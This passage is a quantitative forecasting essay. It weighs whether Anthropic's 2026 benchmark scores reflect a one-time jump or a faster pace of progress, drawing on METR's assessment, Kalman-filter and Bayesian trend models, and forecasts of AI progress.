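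Opus 5 makes it less clear that the jump was limited to the larger tier. In 99 days the Opus series went from 1 point above the old trend line to 5 points above it, a rate of about 28 points a year. Anthropic may have applied the advance behind Mythos Preview to smaller models, for example by distillation. In that case, there was a single jump that reached the two tiers at different times. A faster pace of research would produce the same results at this stage.

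Epoch AI's public ECI score for Fable 5, 162.5, also allowed a check on the April estimates for Mythos Preview. Subtracting the 2.4 points that separate the two Mythos models on Anthropic's index puts Mythos Preview at about 160, just below the range that pointestimate had calculated. Fable 5 was only half a point above the industry's line.

Anthropic's statements about the slope changed more slowly than the scores. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did not change the slope ratios. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one year. METR later read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Boston 25 News reports in *Anthropic is rapidly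 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026).

In late September the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave about 1.7. METR later estimated 1.9. These figures are weak evidence that the pace itself was rising, because the first is a lower bound and the estimates share most of their models.

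### November: METR's fit

In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR fitted a trend whose slope could change in October 2025. It found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The later trend rises 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15. If the earlier pace is held at 15, the interval corresponds to a later pace of 23 to 43 points a year.

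Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainest statement of the result, that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This is consistent with the slopes, since one year at 29 points a year gives nearly the same gain as two years at 15.

METR thinks Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks is about twice what it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It makes sense for this range to be wider than the statistical interval from METR's fit, because that interval can't cover every doubt about the index or the baseline. For example, METR worries that growth before the break was unusually slow. If a more typical pace were 18 points instead of 15, the ratio would be 1.6.

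Including the new unreleased models raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace of 15 points a year, an increase of 3 points a year. These models matter more than that increase suggests because they extend the series past the summer, when the public scores were still consistent with a single jump.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom thezvi quotes, concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company appears to have already crossed its threshold. That conclusion doesn't follow from METR's plausible range alone, since about half of the range is below a factor of two.

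### Can a single jump explain the public models?

A slope ratio well above 1 doesn't by itself refute a single jump. If an analyst fits one straight line to a period that contains a jump, the line tilts to accommodate it. For models spread evenly over the period, the fitted slope is

$$b_{\text{fitted}} = b + \frac{6J\,u(1-u)}{W}$$

where $b$ is the true pace, $J$ is the size of the jump, $W$ is the length of the period in years, and $u$ is the fraction of the period that comes before the jump. Mythos Preview came out almost exactly halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. With a jump of 5.8 points and an unchanged pace of 13.6,

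$$b_{\text{fitted}} = 13.6 + 6 \times 5.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 22.3$$

which is 1.64 times the true pace. If the later line has to start where the earlier one ends, the ratio is 1.48. So one jump with no acceleration at all would produce roughly the ratios in the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cards. Even 1.9 would require a jump of only 8.2 points, about one prediction error more than Anthropic measured.

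If Claude Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump, the models after it should follow a line parallel to the old trend, and through July they did. Thezvi's case against a single jump therefore rests on the internal models.

The internal models are evidence for a change of slope, but probably weaker evidence than their position on the chart suggests. dprkay's reanalysis allows a jump at the first Mythos model and finds a slope 1.63 times the earlier one afterwards. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, that would put a model in early October about 10 points above the old line, instead of the 5.8 points a jump alone would give. The difference of about 4 points is about two standard errors for a single score. But if METR dated an internal model to the end of its training, two months before it would have come out, the date alone would put it 2.3 points too high relative to the line.

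Some public evidence points the same way. dprkay observes that Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, is close to the steep line through the Mythos models. If the Opus series were only catching up with a one-off jump, it would reach no higher than a line parallel to the old trend. On the public ECI, Globaia's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 in November is 174, which is 11.5 points above Fable 5, which came five months earlier. The old pace would have added about 6 points in that time. The Fable 5.2 figure is recent and may turn out to be an outlier, as Mythos Preview's could have in April.

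METR's reasoning also supports a lasting change. As Rodriguez summarises it, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it continued. This argument holds only if the speed-up did continue, which again depends mostly on the models after July. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether METR had better evidence than the scores.

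### A jump with a new slope, or a pace that keeps rising

dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. METR's confidence that compute growth did not cause the acceleration doesn't exclude one. dprkay suggests that METR may mean only that training compute did not start doubling faster. One unusually large run, followed by growth at the usual rate, would fit that statement.

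A new model's help takes time to show up in its successors, so the steeper slope after April is hard to attribute to Mythos Preview itself. dprkay therefore thinks the reanalysis works only if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and Mythos Preview came in the middle of it. dprkay currently guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that old pace.

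One would expect the pace to rise in this way, even without a jump, if there were a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better models and those models then help more. To see whether one could use the scores to distinguish a steady rise in pace from a jump, suppose that the pace rose steadily from October 2025 and brought Anthropic to the same 10 points above the old line a year later.

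| Model | Measured | Jump only | Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | Steadily rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | 5.9 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| A model in early October | – | 5.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

For the three measured models, the jump with a new slope and the rising pace fit about equally well, with sums of squared errors of about 13 and 14. The jump alone fits much better, with a sum below 1, but it is the only one of the three explanations that predicts no further lead by October.

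The ranking changes if Opus 4.7 counts as part of the same series. The rising pace predicts 2.9 for it, fairly close to the measured 1.0, while both versions of the jump predict about 6. With all four models, the sums are 17 for the rising pace, 24 for the jump alone and 38 for the jump with a new slope. Whether an analyst sees a jump or a gradual acceleration in these scores therefore depends on whether they believe in separate tiers. If the acceleration was gradual, Mythos Preview scored a little high by chance and Opus 4.7 a little low.

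The two accounts would soon diverge, with the rising pace putting Anthropic about 8 points higher by April 2027 than the jump followed by a constant slope. Until then, the straight line that METR drew after October 2025 doesn't settle which is right. dprkay suggests that indices like the AECI may tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark makers respond to models' progress or developers train towards the benchmarks. dprkay also allows that the apparent bend could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

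### Which April readings held up

The interpretation that has held up best is that Mythos Preview was close to the industry's trend on a broad index. Fable 5 was almost exactly on that trend in June, and Opus 5 was about 2 points below it in July.

The most dramatic extrapolations soon proved wrong. The forecaster who doubted that the jump would last also worked out a scenario in which Anthropic kept improving at three times its old pace. In that scenario, Anthropic's best AECI score would have risen by 12 points by 24 July, but it rose by only 3.2. The view that Mythos Preview was simply an outlier also proved wrong, since Mythos 5 did not fall back.

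Todd had proposed a better test than either, which was whether the next one or two large releases were also above the trend. Fable 5 was well above Anthropic's own trend but barely above the industry's, which supports his suggestion that Anthropic was catching up.

Anthropic's April ratio of 1.86 is close to METR's later figure of 1.9, but nearly all of it came from Mythos Preview's own score, and the next two records rose more slowly than it implied. Someone who announced in April that the pace had doubled may have been right, but a single jump would have explained the evidence they had equally well.

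A level shift at Mythos Preview remains likely, at least for Anthropic's larger models. A level shift with no change in pace is still possible if the internal models' dates or scores make them look better than they are, but this is now harder to defend than a change in pace. It is unclear whether Anthropic has settled at a new constant pace or is still speeding up.

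## Turning the result into a new rate and a forecast

Analysts who extrapolated from a single reading of Mythos Preview in April were often wrong within months. A forecast is safer if it keeps every plausible reading and weights each by its probability.

### Averaging over the readings

As an illustration, suppose the old trend is 14 ECI points a year. After a surprising score, the analyst gives a 60% chance that the trend is unchanged, 25% to a level shift with the old pace afterwards, and 15% to a slope change that doubles the pace. The average rate is

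$$0.60 \times 14 + 0.25 \times 14 + 0.15 \times 28 = 16.1 \text{ points per year}$$

The level shift doesn't affect this average.

The average pace of 16 points a year hides the differences between the three readings, none of which gives that pace. Suppose the surprising model came two months after the last on-trend model and scored 5.8 points above the old line. A year after that on-trend model, the best score should be 14 points higher if nothing changed, 19.8 points higher after a level shift and 28 points higher after the slope change. The weighted average gain is 17.6 points.

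If single scores vary around each prediction with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a forecast centred on a gain of 17.6 points gives about a 0.1% chance of gaining more than 25. A forecast that keeps all three readings separate gives a 14% chance. An organisation that needs a year to prepare for a model at that level would act on a 14% chance but ignore a 0.1% chance.

Averages are also misleading when growth is exponential. Suppose a time horizon has an 85% chance of doubling every four months and a 15% chance of doubling every two. It would grow eightfold or 64-fold in a year, and the probability-weighted average is about 16-fold. Averaging the rates first gives 3.45 doublings a year, or about 11-fold growth. The most likely outcome is still eightfold growth. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by listing each outcome with its probability.

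### Letting the pace drift

The mixture above assumes that the pace stays fixed except at a rare break. The local linear trend model instead lets it drift a little all the time:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \beta_{t-1}\Delta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the score, $\mu_t$ the true level of the trend, $\beta_t$ its slope and $\Delta_t$ the time since the previous model. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ affects one score only, while the drift $\zeta_t$ changes the slope for good. (The general version also lets the level take random steps, which leaves less of each surprise for the slope to explain.)

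The Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers have long used to track aircraft and spacecraft, updates the slope with each new score:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} + K e, \qquad K = \frac{C}{V + \sigma^2}$$

The residual is $e$, and the Kalman gain $K$ sets how far the slope moves for each point of residual. $V$ is the variance of the predicted level, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $C$ is the covariance between the errors in the predicted level and in the slope. If the slope may have drifted a lot, $C$ is large, because a high score is then more likely to mean that the slope has risen.

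The table uses the earlier example of eight models released three months apart, followed by a ninth with a residual of 5.8 points. The noise is 2 points and the old slope is 14.

| Typical drift in the slope per quarter (points per year) | Kalman gain | New slope (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 21.0 |

With no drift, the filter gives the same answer as refitting one straight line. The gain depends only on the ratio of drift to noise, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

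Past data give a rough value for the drift. Epoch AI's first study found one change in four years, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Spread over 16 quarters, that is equivalent to a typical drift of 1.8 points a quarter ($7.2/\sqrt{16}$), close to the third row. This estimate rests on a single event, which is weak evidence for a number that affects the answer this much.

The filter corrects itself if the surprise was noise. In the third row, a tenth model back on the old line would cut the estimated slope from 18.1 to 15.3. The filter handles a level shift less well. If the tenth model is again 5.8 points above the old line, the estimated slope rises to 19.3 although the true slope is still 14. It then takes several more releases to come back down.

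The filter also adjusts the slope in proportion to the residual. An analyst who expects the pace to change in rare breaks should instead nearly ignore small residuals and react strongly to very large ones. The drift model therefore suits a pace that changes gradually, as it might if AI help with research grew month by month.

### The forecast that separates the readings

Before the next model comes out, the analyst should write down what each reading predicts for it. The next table gives the expected distance above the old line, with time counted from the last on-trend model. The surprising model came out two months after that one and had a residual of 5.8 points.

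| Reading | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 5.8 (by chance) | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Slope doubles, from 14 to 28 | 2.3 (the rest is noise) | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Slope change that fully explains the first score | 5.8 | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The last reading implies a total pace of about 49 points a year. A model at six months would confirm or refute that and show whether the surprising model was an outlier.

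It would give almost no evidence about whether the pace had doubled or the level had shifted, because those two lines cross after five months. The gap between them reaches 8 points only after a year. This is a problem because a doubling is a much more believable slope change than a rise to 49 points a year.

Suppose the analyst starts from the earlier probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, uses noise of 3 points, and sees a model at six months that is 6 points above the old line. The chance of an unchanged trend drops to 17%, while a level shift rises to 53% and a doubled slope to 30%. The average rate rises from 16.1 to 18.2 points a year, even though the score is almost exactly what a level shift predicts. If a second model at twelve months is again 6 points above the old line, the chance of a level shift rises to 94%. If it is 14 points above, the chance of a doubled slope rises to 96%.

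A written forecast of this kind should specify the measure, the dates and which models count. It should count models that don't set a record as well as those that do.

### How forecasters revised their rates

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. That raises expected growth from 4.5-fold a year to between 6.3-fold and eightfold. Two other estimates support the new range without relying on Mythos Preview. METR's January fit to models since 2023 already gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The ECI trend of 14 points a year implies about the same doubling time, using Epoch AI's rough conversion of five points to one doubling.

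Todd did not update his rate that spring because he thought a single data point barely changes the best guess. Instead, he gave two forecasts. He expected something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if the trend continued, and in one to two years if progress had accelerated. He also converted Anthropic's index into time horizons for Mythos Preview, about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%, and told readers to watch the 80% figure.

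By November, Todd was extrapolating a different series, according to thezvi. Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The series has six monthly values, which Anthropic based on ratings by Claude. Globaia reports that Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time.

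The AI Futures Project revised its forecast again on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The project took METR's estimate of a doubled pace, with about 80% of the gain due to AI, and ran its own model of AI development on the cases that matched that estimate. The resulting forecast is about five months ahead of the project's *AI 2027* scenario. All six forecasters who worked on the revision now expect an AI that matches the best human researchers at an AI company during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They call the analysis highly preliminary.

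This revision rests on one organisation's judgement of one company, and its size depends heavily on what happens to the pace next. Globaia contrasts a "one-time jump" in the pace of progress, which is a slope change and not a level shift, with a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, writing in *Scheme*, point out that METR's findings fit both. They also consider a third possibility, that one bigger training run produced much of the apparent gain and the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times. In that case they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

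The table adds a plain level shift and some assumed probabilities, as an illustration.

| Reading | Progress in 2027, in years at the old pace | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift only | 1 | 15% |
| One large training run and a small speed-up | 1.2 to 1.5 | 25% |
| Pace stays at twice the old one | 2 | 40% |
| Feedback loop | 4 to 5 | 20% |

The average is about 2.2 years, close to the figure in the third row, but two-fifths of it comes from the feedback loop. Two forecasters could agree on everything up to November 2026 and still get very different averages if one thought a loop was twice as likely as the other did.

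How much a forecaster revised also depended on what they had already expected. thezvi made only minor changes after METR's report because he had expected a speed-up of about that size, while METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Naam doubts that benchmark trends carry over to everyday research, partly because of how benchmark tasks are chosen. A program has to be able to mark each task as passed or failed, so benchmarks favour clear-cut problems over the messier work that researchers do.

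### The newest case, Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, gives it an ECI of 174. Extending Epoch AI's line for reasoning models to that date at 14 points a year gives 167.9. The residual seems to be 6.1 points, or about five months of progress.

But the line and the score come from different editions of the index. GPT-4 scored 126 in the edition used for the line and scores 122 on Globaia's chart. Recent models' scores have risen instead. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 in September, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October. So part of the 6.1 points may come from refitting the index.

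GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, shows how to reduce this problem. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 166, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 in the same edition. In the edition behind the line, Sol was 2.1 points below the trend. Astra scored 4 points more than Sol, and the trend rose 2.1 points in the 56 days between them:

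$$-2.1 + 4 - 2.1 = -0.2 \text{ points}$$

Astra was therefore on the trend, give or take a point for rounding, and gave no reason to change the rate. (It was less even than that suggests. Its score was 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167.)

The same chain of comparisons can place Fable 5.2 relative to the trend line. Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra and scored 2 points less in Lee's edition, which puts it 2.1 points below the line. Fable 5.2 scored 8 points above Fable 5.1's October score, and the trend rose 2.6 points between the two releases. Fable 5.2's residual is therefore 3.3 points instead of 6.1. The last step still compares an October score with a November one, so 3.3 could be too high if the latest refit raised scores again.

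The next step is to estimate how likely a break in the trend seemed before the score was known. AI's record suggests a 5% to 10% chance per release, but METR had reported a doubled pace at Anthropic four days earlier, so 20% seems defensible. A higher figure would be hard to justify because Fable 5.2 may be a version of one of the unreleased models behind METR's estimate, in which case the same evidence would be counted twice.

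The calculation below splits the 20% equally between a level shift and a slope change. It assumes noise of 2.5 points, close to the width of Epoch AI's prediction interval. It also assumes prior spreads of 6 points for a level shift and 15 points a year for a slope change since Astra. These assumptions make the calculation illustrative, and neither Epoch AI nor METR has endorsed it.

| | Scores as published | Chained through shared editions |
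|---|---|---|
| Residual | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Bayes factor, level shift | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Bayes factor, slope change | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Probability of an unchanged trend | 49% | 81% |
| Probability of a level shift | 30% | 8% |
| Probability of a slope change | 21% | 11% |
| Average rate (points per year) | 17.8 | 15.1 |

The revised rate is between 15 and 18 points a year, and the whole range comes from the choice of edition. With the chained residual, the score is hardly evidence of a break. An analyst with the full November table could improve this estimate by refitting the trend to that table's scores for older models.

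OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2 leads the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it ties with its competitors at 62. This early evidence makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's high score is due to something peculiar to that model. It doesn't show whether all these models are above the old trend, because the current version of the index covers only the newest models.

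The forecast for the next flagship model should be stated as a gain over Fable 5.2's score, with both scores from the same edition so that refits matter less. For a model released in early May 2027, the expected gain is 1 to 4 points if the trend is unchanged, about 6 if there was a level shift, and 10 to 13 if the slope changed. The ends of each range come from the two residuals. A gain of 12 points would be strong evidence for a faster pace, while a gain of 5 would leave both an unchanged trend and a level shift plausible.
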